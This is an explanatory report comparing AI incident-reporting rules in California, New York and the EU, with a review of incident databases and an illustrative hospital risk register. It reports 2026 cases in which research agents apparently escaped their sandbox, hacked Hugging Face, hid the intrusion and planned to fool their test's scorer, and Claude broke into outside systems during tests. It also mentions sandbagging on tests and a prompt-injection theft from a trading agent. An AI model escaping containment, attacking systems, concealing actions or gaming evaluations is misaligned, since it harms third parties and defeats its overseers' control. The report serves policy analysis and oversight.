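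KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* wrongly describes the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also covers deception, the only kind of incident a developer must report even if nobody has been harmed.

Under California law, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in a death or injury. If a foreign agency copied the weights of a model worth $2 billion and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report it. The $1 billion threshold would not apply, because it covers only losses caused by something the model does. Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights, but they don't have to tell the state about a breach that causes no death or injury.

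SB 53's section on whistleblowers has a second definition of "critical safety incident", which does include the taking of weights if it causes damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower protections cover, but it doesn't change what the company must report.

California's SB 53 does not count ordinary system failures. The bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 would not have qualified. Neither would a wrong dose from a medical chatbot, even if it killed the patient, unless the error was considered a loss of control. SB 53 does not define that term, but it would not usually describe a model giving a bad answer.

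Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must instead tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline is of limited use because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model escaped into a hospital's network and began changing drug orders, the escape would generally not count until a patient was hurt. A court might read the law more broadly, since the legislature asked for it to be interpreted liberally.

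A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of them without names.

### The European Union's deadlines

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences. Under Article 3(49), it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission (2025) points out in draft guidance that the Act does not define "incident" on its own or require anyone to report incidents that are not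 serious.

The Code of Practice turns this into deadlines for the developers who sign it. The deadlines, in Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report within | Categories it can cover |
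|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | System failure, accident, malicious attack |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the taking of model weights | 5 days | Malicious attack, theft |
| A death | 10 days | Accident, malicious attack |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Accident, malicious attack, some system failures |

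The developer only needs to suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Three of the four rows describe harm without specifying a cause. A developer whose chatbot recommended a fatal dose would therefore have to report the death within ten days, whether the cause was a bug, a malicious instruction or a careless doctor who relied on the answer. The developer would not have to decide whether the death was an accident or an attack before it finished investigating. But neither the EU nor California requires developers to report a failure that causes no serious harm, so Claude's bad answers in 2025 would probably not have counted.

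The row on cybersecurity breaches differs from the others because it names a kind of event. The AI Act sets the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk AI systems, but it has no five-day deadline for them, and Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Recital 115, an explanatory passage in the Act, mentions accidental leaks and theft of models as dangers that developers should protect against, and deals with reporting serious incidents separately.

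It is therefore unclear whether the Act itself requires a developer to report a theft of weights that has not yet harmed anyone. A developer could argue that it does not, because Article 3(49) requires one of the consequences it lists, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. The Commission could reply that losing exclusive control of a valuable model is serious harm to property. A developer that has signed the Code can avoid this argument by reporting the theft within five days.

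The Code also requires developers to guard against "accidental model leakage", which it lists among insider threats. It is less clear whether they must report a leak as a breach. The glossary defines the taking of weights as access or transfer by the model itself or by an "unauthorised actor", a term that does not obviously cover members of the public who download a file the company published by mistake.

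A near miss alone does not trigger a report under the Code. If a serious incident occurs, however, the developer must report patterns connected with it, which may include data on near misses. Deception by a model does not trigger a report either, although the Code defines deception to include a model's underperforming when it detects a test. California's law requires more than the Code on this one point.

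### When a model acts by itself

The California and EU texts both cover harm that no human directed, so applying them does not require settling every part of the dispute over whether the Hugging Face intrusion was an accident or an attack.

California's law defines catastrophic risk to include conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This test is hard to apply because murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind as well as their actions. A person who switches off a ventilator might be guilty of murder or might have pressed the wrong button. If a model does the same, somebody has to decide what the imagined human knew and wanted, which requires a view about what the model "knew".

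Cyberattacks are simpler because the law lists them separately, without the comparison to human crimes, so nobody has to decide whether the model committed a crime. But the law does not define "cyberattack", and if the word implies a hostile purpose, intent is again a problem.

The Code counts AI models among possible adversaries. Its definition of insider threats includes "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", and one of its examples is a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. The definition doesn't make the model legally responsible for anything, but a developer that follows it has to design its security as if its own model might try to escape.

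A second set of intrusions, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, shows how the two approaches differ. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Claude broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally given it internet access when it was supposed to be in a simulation. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had found their own way out, Claude apparently used the access it had been given.

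In California's terms, OpenAI's agents evaded their developer's control and Claude arguably did not, though both may have carried out cyberattacks. Under the EU's Measure 9.3, how a model got out doesn't affect whether its developer must report or how soon. It matters later, when the developer has to analyse the root cause. This order seems better, because a company often knows that its model has broken into something well before it knows how.

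### The Hugging Face intrusion under each law

If the models involved were large enough to count as frontier models, three of California's four kinds of incident clearly do not apply. The agents took files from Hugging Face, but not the weights of a frontier model. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was injured. The intrusion was the kind of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk under the law, but the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, which is about 8 percent of the $12.93 billion that Nvidia agreed in September to pay for Hugging Face.

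Whether the incident involved deception under the law is harder to decide. WSHU's *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents tried to conceal the hack. The law requires deception of the developer, so hiding the hack from Hugging Face would not be enough. But the scorer that most of the agents planned to fool was part of OpenAI's own test, so their plan comes close to trying to subvert the developer's monitoring.

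The law's exclusion for tests applies only to deception, and only when the test is "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to find out whether models could exploit weaknesses in software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably would not apply. KQED overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

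OpenAI's better defence is that the law also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that it did not, citing the unusual conditions of the test and the models' better behaviour in its follow-up tests. A regulator could answer that agents able to break into a company without direction make a billion-dollar attack more likely.

According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state concluded that the intrusion did not meet the threshold. That reading is defensible, but the law's text does not settle the matter. The reading made little practical difference in this case, because OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion on July 20 and disclosed it publicly on July 21, and a report would not have been due until August 4. The definition matters much more for the 50 or so other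 losses of control that, if California's allegation is correct, OpenAI did not make public.

The result would have been the same under New York's law, but with an earlier deadline. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, defines the same four kinds of incident in almost the same words. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, which would have made the deadline July 23. But the act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

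New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the state's 72-hour reporting deadline as an improvement on California's 15 days. For most incidents, the definition of an incident will matter more than the deadline. An earlier draft, which the Senate printed as S. 6953-A, had a much broader definition. It would have covered the theft, escape or inadvertent release of a model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request. Nobody had to be hurt, but the event had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, which the draft set at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

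Under that draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the intrusion. The draft also treated some models distilled from frontier models as frontier models, but the final text does not. Descriptions of the act written in 2025 are therefore unreliable. For instance, Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists lower penalties as a feature of California's law, but since the amendment the maximum for a first violation has been $1 million in both states.

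Of these texts, the EU's Code most clearly covers the intrusion, which was a cyberattack that a model carried out. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it had until July 25 to submit an initial report. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI seems to have met the deadline, provided that what it told the officials included the required details.

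An earlier event is harder to judge. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of one of its own software services. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due on July 10, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The initial report must describe the chain of events and what the company intends to do about it. Writing one might have led somebody at OpenAI to ask why the agents kept behaving this way, though the Commission could hardly have stopped them in a day.

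### Does EU law cover research models?

All this assumes that the AI Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic could dispute. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

There are also good arguments that events before release count. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use, and Recital 115 mentions serious incidents that development causes. These passages would have little effect if nothing before release counted. The Code also commits developers to managing risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. This shows how the Code's drafters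 understood the duty, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but lawmakers probably meant planned trials with real users, not a test that escaped the laboratory.

The remaining agents, the smaller group, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI distinguished from the "pre-release model" in its announcement. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption for work before release is hard to apply to it, so the Commission may have a stronger case over these agents.

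In early December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision could slip to January. Its anonymous sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this theory, the companies would have broken the law by preparing their tests inadequately, and the intrusions would be evidence of that.

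Officially, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, which it received on November 24, according to KultureGeek. It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their risk assessments since. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, about three weeks after the intrusion, so OpenAI may also argue that the Commission can't fine it for what happened in July.

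### What American officials did instead

US officials responded mainly with powers that do not depend on the definition of an AI incident. In August, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack until it could show that it could test safely. On August 24, Alabama announced an investigation. Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe broke state consumer protection laws.

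That is an unusual use of such laws, since the most obvious victim was another company, not a consumer. The states' description of the event is also questionable, because OpenAI had not released the research model in the ordinary sense. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that, according to the coalition, OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. The EU's exemption depends on whether a model has been released.

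In September, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong said his state would join a multistate investigation. According to WSHU, members of a congressional subcommittee also asked OpenAI for documents by October 1. They claimed the company had let its tests continue despite evidence that the agents were out of control.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on October 1, before the state sued the company. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* also reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

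SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, so an event that is not a critical safety incident can still lead to a lawsuit. But somebody has to know about the event before they can sue. California could investigate the Hugging Face intrusion because the victim noticed it and OpenAI admitted its part. Without a duty to report, the state may never learn of an escape that nobody outside the company notices.

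### Should the thresholds be lower?

The best argument for lower thresholds comes from SB 53's stated purpose. The legislature wrote that timely reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. But three of the four kinds of incident count only after someone has been hurt or damage has passed $1 billion. A report that arrives after the first injury is of limited use, especially for stolen weights, because a government can do most about a theft before the thief has used the model.

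OpenAI now wants a broader law too. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would fit that description. The quoted passage does not include a duty to report what the monitoring finds. Engadget also writes that OpenAI opposed "the bill in 2024", which must mean SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, because SB 53 dates from 2025.

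Two bills in Congress would go further. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, explains that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would also cover some near misses, in which serious harm to national security or public safety was avoided only by luck or because someone other than the developer prevented it. Hugging Face's own staff locked the agents out, so the intrusion might qualify if the harm they prevented would have been serious enough. PYMNTS reports that developers would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department, which would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours.

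SB 53 is deliberately narrow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described its approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. State senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. By September, Pho reports, he was saying that Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

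Companies have objected mainly to the cost. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that state laws of any kind would burden AI companies, which already face dozens of them. This objection seems weak for incident reports alone. Writing up the 80 losses of control that California alleges, at 100 hours each, would have taken 8,000 hours, or about four people's work for a year, which is a small cost for a company of OpenAI's size.

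A more serious objection is that low thresholds could produce too many reports. If every loss of control counts, trivial escapes may require the same paperwork as serious ones, and a small office could miss the serious ones. A company that must report whatever it finds also has a reason not to look very hard. California reduces that incentive somewhat by keeping reports confidential, and the Code does so by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

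These objections apply less to some events than to others. Thefts of weights and break-ins at other companies should be rare, are fairly easy to define, and call for a quick response, so there is a good case for requiring prompt reports even if nobody is hurt. Minor escapes inside a developer's own network are probably much more common, and periodic totals may be enough. California already has a channel for periodic reports, because large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

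Changing the definition of "critical safety incident" would take a new law. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review three other definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Those definitions concern which models and developers the law covers.

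## Sorting recorded incidents: what the databases show

California keeps the incident reports it receives confidential, so anyone counting AI incidents must rely mostly on public databases, which draw heavily on news stories. The main databases label whether the harm was intentional, which is the closest they come to sorting events into failures, accidents, attacks and thefts.

### How events get into the databases

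The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and each event gets a number. In mid-November 2026 the numbers reached 1,828. That entry concerns an attempt by AI agents, run by a safety-testing firm, to exploit weaknesses in the website of the research organisation Epoch AI.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a mostly automatic process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards groups that seem to have nothing to do with AI incidents, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the summary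 and fills in details such as severity.

The OECD defines an *incident* as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and a *hazard* as an event in which it could plausibly lead to harm. The label therefore depends on whether harm occurred. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks as an incident, but lists AI-driven attacks on two Greek ministries as a hazard because security staff stopped them in time.

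Most near misses would count as hazards, but so do many other things. Of 17 entries from December 1 and 2, 2026, nine were hazards, and at least six of those were warnings or forecasts, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction.

The two collections grow at very different speeds. The OECD's monitor had more than 16,600 entries in July 2026, according to *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, and about 19,565 in early December. The AI Incident Database added 210 from the end of July to mid-November. A total from either one therefore depends as much on how it collects events as on how many occurred.

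### Risks on paper and events on record

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies risks described in documents, whether or not anything has happened. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) took 1,725 risks from 74 papers and reports that propose lists of AI risks. If ten of those documents warned about stolen model weights, the repository could have ten entries on the subject even if nobody had ever stolen any.

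The *causal taxonomy* classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional (an expected outcome of pursuing a goal), and whether it occurs before or after deployment.

They could answer these questions for 1,480 of the risks, or 86 percent. They report that 136 of the other 245 gave too little information and that they discarded 87 for not fitting their definition of a risk, which leaves 22 unexplained. They also put many of the 1,480 under "other" for at least one question, including about 30 percent of them for the question on intent. Adding the 245 means that about 40 percent of the original entries have no clear answer on whether the harm would be intentional.

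The AI Incident Database has applied the same three questions to 988 of its recorded incidents, using automatic labels.

| Question | Answer | Share of described risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | AI | 42% | 71% |
| | Human | 38% | 28% |
| | Other | 21% | 1% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| | Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| | Other | About 30% | 1% |
| Timing | Before deployment | 13% | 2% |
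| | After deployment | 62% | 97% |
| | Other | 25% | 1% |

The AI Incident Database covers harm from deployed systems, so it leaves out most events before deployment by design. The 13 percent is the share of entries in the documents that concern the stage before deployment, not a measure of how likely or serious the risks are. The table is therefore not evidence that experts worry too much about that stage.

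The Hugging Face intrusion shows how hard it can be to answer these questions for a single event. AI arguably caused it, and it happened mostly before deployment, but whether it was intentional depends on whose goal counts, the agents' or that of OpenAI's staff.

"Intentional" is also much broader than "malicious". Only 283 of the 988 incidents are classed under malicious actors and misuse, so at least 133 of the 416 intentional ones must be classed under something else. One newer entry concerns pricing software that allegedly helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices. If the allegation is true, the higher prices were intentional but did not result from an attack.

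The labels for cause are odd too. Only 289 incidents are labelled as having a cause other than AI, so at least 127 of the intentional incidents must be labelled as caused by AI. Some of these may be scams in which the labelling model listed the software as the cause instead of the scammer.

Even the count of malicious incidents is a poor measure of attacks on AI systems. Fraud and manipulation account for 193 of the 283, and disinformation and surveillance for another 84. If the labels are consistent, only six involve cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Attacks on AI systems are grouped with privacy leaks under a separate heading, which contains 76 incidents, or less than 8 percent of the total. A bank that used the 42 percent figure to judge the danger to its own chatbot would mostly be counting other things, such as deepfake scams.

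These labels cover only a little over half the incidents the database had numbered by November 2026, and they aren't separated by year. For recent events, the best substitute is a breakdown by theme. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026 into ten groups. Three groups (scams, political influence and sexual imagery) consist mostly of deliberate acts and contain 64 incidents, or 43 percent. Two more (errors in legal and other formal records, and problems with vehicles and robots) are mostly unintentional and contain 37, or 25 percent. The remaining 47 incidents are too mixed to classify as deliberate or unintentional without reading each one.

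### Whether labellers agree

Counts of incidents by intent or severity are only as reliable as the labels behind them. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test in which two experts independently classified the same ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and close ratings count as partial agreement. These scores are usually called "fair" and "moderate", respectively.

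The low score for severity is a problem for any definition of security that depends on *critical* events. If two experts read the same reports and disagree about how bad the harm was, they may also disagree about whether the system was secure.

The researchers then compared eight language models' classifications with the answers the two experts settled on after discussion. At first, four of the models did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. With clearer instructions, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, agreed with those answers at least as closely as the experts agreed with each other on every classification.

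That result is encouraging but probably overstates the model's accuracy. The researchers developed the instructions on the same ten incidents they used for the test, and they plan to check the method on others. The comparison with the experts is also uneven. If two experts agree on 60 percent of incidents and each wins half of the remaining arguments, each will match the final answers 80 percent of the time. A model that matches those answers 60 percent of the time has equalled the experts' agreement with each other but is less accurate than either of them.

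The causal questions were the easiest for the models, and moderate errors would not change the split on intent much. If a labeller gets intent wrong one time in ten in both directions, a true share of 40 percent intentional will appear as 42 percent. Rare labels are much less reliable. A labeller who wrongly labelled 2 percent of the post-deployment incidents as pre-deployment would produce about 19 false cases, almost as many as the 22 incidents the database lists under that label.

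### A form for security incidents

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, which first appeared in December 2024, proposes a more detailed form for reporting AI security incidents. It draws on twelve 30- to 60-minute calls in mid-2024 with experienced practitioners about what they would want in a reporting scheme. The practitioners worked in the security industry, AI governance, market oversight and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

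The resulting form keeps vulnerabilities and incidents in separate, linked records. One vulnerability can lead to several incidents, and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, would have a vulnerability record but no linked incident.

The form also covers where the model's data, weights and code came from, who had access to them, which defences were in place, and whether the same thing could happen to other systems. These details could help another company judge whether it is exposed, which a news summary rarely does.

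People could sort the same event differently because the definition of an AI security incident is inconsistent with the form. The definition requires harm and an effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, but it does not mention an attacker. If a power cut disables a hospital's diagnostic system and a patient is harmed, the event seems to qualify. But the form also has a field for the attacker's intent, which is meant to confirm that the event was a security incident, and the power cut would fail that check.

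The form's developers tested it in two rounds. Two of them applied it to 16 incidents, and they revised the questions. Three of them then used the new version on five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement by dividing the number of labels the coders shared by the number any of them used. For example, if two people each choose six labels and have five in common, the result is 5/7, or about 0.71. Agreement in the test also averaged about 0.71, and ranged from 0.65 to 0.78.

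This is good agreement, but it was measured on very few incidents and among people who had helped design the form. They disagreed most about harm, which also often divided the experts in MIT's test, and they had trouble judging whether an incident could affect other systems. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, so the paper recommends using language models only to support human labelling.

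Early users found the form bureaucratic because it asked for information they did not have or did not want to share outside their company. It does not yet cover AI agents or the use of AI to attack other systems, so it leaves out much of what happened in 2026. Even so, the European standards body ETSI chose it as the basis for a standard on exchanging information about AI security incidents.

### One form or two?

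The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes a common form for all AI incidents, with 29 criteria that countries and industries can share while keeping their own laws. A regulator can then compare a robot injury in one country with one in another, and researchers can add up reports from both.

OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, an article that gives its authors' own views, argues that these criteria are not enough for attacks. Its authors have worked with several of the people behind *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, so it is not independent support for that form. They give three examples, among others:

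- A traffic camera in Britain misread text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and an unrelated person received a fine. The article classes this as accidental.
- Fraudsters in China allegedly used AI face-swapping to fool a facial recognition system. This is intentional, and therefore a security incident.
- Someone allegedly used fraudulent prompts to make an AI trading agent transfer 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether. This is intentional too.

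The first example shows why an investigator needs to know whether an incident was deliberate. If the pedestrian had printed the shirt to get a neighbour fined, the camera would have made the same mistake and the neighbour would have received the same letter. A better camera might help in both cases, but someone who did it on purpose could do it again, and so could anyone who read about it.

The other two examples do not fit neatly into the four categories used here. The fraudsters in China attacked one AI system with another. The cryptocurrency theft was an ordinary theft of money, not of a model, its data or the secrets behind it. An assessor would record it as a malicious attack, and perhaps also as a system failure if the agent was supposed to reject such prompts.

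The article proposes additional fields for security incidents, such as the type of vulnerability, and a careful process for disclosing them. Publishing a weakness mainly helps defenders if attackers already know about it, but mainly helps attackers if hardly anyone knows and it hasn't been fixed. A public database that listed every detail immediately could therefore cause new incidents. Aim Security avoided this risk with EchoLeak by waiting for Microsoft's fix before publishing.

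There are also good reasons to keep a common form. The article concedes that security incidents need the shared fields too, and that requiring attack details after a robot injury could obscure the information that matters. Separate forms would also force people to decide whether there was an attacker before they know. Hugging Face would at first have filed its intrusion as an attack, and that label became doubtful once OpenAI came forward. Somebody could correct one field in a single record, but with separate systems the event might stay in the wrong one or end up in both.

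The best arrangement seems to be one initial form for every incident, with extra security questions for people who suspect an attack. The database could withhold the answers to those questions until a fix exists. The article proposes a similar option, which is to add conditional fields to the OECD's framework. It also calls for a clear way to reclassify an ordinary incident as a security incident when evidence of an attack turns up.

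### What the counts leave out

Reported incidents have risen quickly. According to Booth (2026), reports in the AI Incident Database grew by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Globaia, which keeps its own selection of incidents, cites a count of 362 for 2025 from Stanford's AI Index, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022.

Part of any such rise may come from where editors look. Of the 25 incidents of political influence that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, 14 concerned Kosovo. Atherton says that reports about the country's election led him to search its local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Without his search, these events might have stayed out of the international record, and many others may be missing from countries whose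 local press nobody has searched.

The press also covers some kinds of event more than others. A celebrity deepfake is more likely to make the news than a medical summary with a wrong number in it, and minor collisions are rarely reported. In the same three months, the database added 18 incidents involving vehicles, robots and other physical systems worldwide, far fewer than the 186 crashes that Waymo reported for one county in about nine months. Most other uses of AI have no comparable official record.

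Databases are especially likely to omit thefts and near misses. They cannot list a theft the victim has not noticed, as with Linwei Ding's copying of Google's files, and companies usually have little reason to announce a near miss.

Other errors inflate the counts. The OECD's monitor lists some lawsuits as incidents based on the plaintiffs' allegations, before any court has ruled. It can also count old events again. An entry dated December 2, 2026 covers Anthropic's use of pirated books, a case the company agreed to settle in 2025. The OECD acknowledges that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to show up as a separate event.

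Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. As with robotaxi crashes, that depends on the rate, and nobody knows how many times AI as a whole is used. For context, the OECD compares incidents with all news about AI, and finds that incidents' share of the news has fallen even though they seem to be getting more attention. But that share could fall simply because newspapers published more articles about AI companies' stock prices.

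## Assessing the four kinds of risk: a worked example

Public incident counts mostly reflect what the press covers, so a hospital cannot use them to work out how likely its AI system is to harm somebody. The hospital has to make its own estimates, which it can record in a risk register, a table of the events an organisation worries about, with the likelihood and impact of each.

Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that answers one million questions a year from doctors and nurses, mostly about doses. The assistant reads patients' records and the referral letters that outside clinics send, and it logs every conversation. Every number about this hospital is illustrative.

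### The register

| Category | Event | Calculation (illustrative) | Expected loss per year (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | The assistant gives a wrong answer and staff notice | 1,000,000 uses × 1 in 100 × $5 | $50,000 |
| Accident | A patient gets ten times the right dose by mistake | 1,000,000 uses × 1 in 1,000,000 × $2 million | $2 million |
| Malicious attack | An intruder causes 25 such overdoses | 5% chance of an attempt × 40% chance of success × $50 million | $1 million |
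| Theft | Someone copies the conversation logs | 2% chance × a single loss of $20 million | $400,000 |

The hospital can measure its failure rate. If staff check 10,000 answers, they will find 100 wrong ones, give or take 20. The accident rate is much harder to measure because overdoses are rare, as deaths are in a robotaxi fleet. Even if the hospital has no overdoses in its first year, the true rate could be as high as three in a million, which would triple the expected loss.

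Multiplying by the number of uses makes no sense for an attack, because an intruder does not try more often when nurses ask more questions. The 5 percent is only a guess, and it could rise to 50 percent as soon as somebody publishes the flaw.

The loss from theft depends on who gets the copy. If an employee copies the logs to read about a neighbour, the hospital might spend $1 million on an investigation and on informing patients, and the expected loss falls to $20,000. An extortion gang that publishes everything might cost the hospital $20 million. A foreign intelligence service looking for politicians' illnesses might cost the hospital nothing, because the hospital would never find out. The harm would fall on the patients and would be hard to value in dollars.

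In ten years the hospital can expect ten accidents, but it can lose the secrecy of the same logs only once. If the chance of theft is 2 percent a year, the chance that somebody copies the logs within ten years is 18 percent. Because that loss is permanent, it may be more useful to state which attackers the storage could stop, as RAND does for model weights with its security levels, than to guess a probability.

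The four expected losses add up to $3.45 million, but only the $50,000 for failures is based on something the hospital can measure well. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much the hospital should spend on safety and security.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The accidental overdose happens only if three conditions coincide:

- The referral letter has an unusual layout that makes the assistant misread the patient's weight (1 in 1,000 questions).
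- The hospital has no weight of its own on record, so the assistant relies on the letter (1 in 100).
- The pharmacist does not notice the wrong dose (1 in 10).

If the conditions are independent, they coincide once in a million questions. But suppose an intruder gets into an outside clinic's computers and can edit its letters. The intruder uses the bad layout every time, picks patients who are new to the hospital, and adds a sentence that explains the high dose. None of the conditions is unlikely any more. Qi and colleagues warned of this kind of case, in which an attacker may be able to trigger a one-in-a-million fault every time.

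Suppose the hospital weighs more patients on arrival, so that only 1 question in 1,000 concerns a patient without a recorded weight. The accident becomes ten times rarer, and its expected loss falls from $2 million to $200,000. The expected losses from failure and theft stay the same. So does the expected loss from an attack, because the intruder needs only 25 patients and staff still ask 1,000 questions a year about patients without a recorded weight. The expected loss from an attack has gone from half the loss from accidents to five times that loss. If the hospital judged its security by its accident record, it would wrongly conclude that it had become ten times safer from attackers too.

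Rarity does help against an attacker who has to find the flaw by trial and error. A million random questions have a 63 percent chance of triggering a one-in-a-million flaw, but only about a 10 percent chance of triggering one ten times rarer. However, attackers rarely search at random, and once one has found the flaw, the others don't need to search. Someone who has stolen a copy of the model can also experiment on it without the hospital noticing, so a theft can make an attack more likely.

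Qi and colleagues express the difference mathematically. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that input *x* occurs and *L*(*x*) the loss if it does. Safety work usually tries to minimise the average loss, Σ *p*(*x*)*L*(*x*). Security work tries to minimise the largest *L*(*x*) among the inputs that an adversary can supply. Making an input rarer doesn't reduce this maximum, because it doesn't depend on *p*(*x*).

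Qi and colleagues point out that an organisation focused on strong defences against the worst case may neglect cheap measures that prevent accidents, even if a determined attacker can get around them. One such measure is an on-screen warning about unusual doses. The intruder can use the letter to explain the warning away, but the warning could still prevent many honest mistakes.

The hospital can often limit the worst case without knowing how likely an attack is. If the assistant stops reading a clinic's letters after two unusual doses, an intruder can harm perhaps two patients instead of 25. The loss from a successful attack then falls from $50 million to $4 million, and the expected loss falls from $1 million to $80,000, even though the 5 percent figure is still a guess.

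Whether an event was an accident or an attack may also affect who pays. Qi and colleagues explain that in the United States, a company with no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model causes. If the company followed good practice and somebody deliberately got around its safeguards, a court might decide that it did not cause the harm.

### Four ways to find what could go wrong

A register is only as good as its list of events. Engineers have several methods for making this list, and each suits some kinds of risk better than others.

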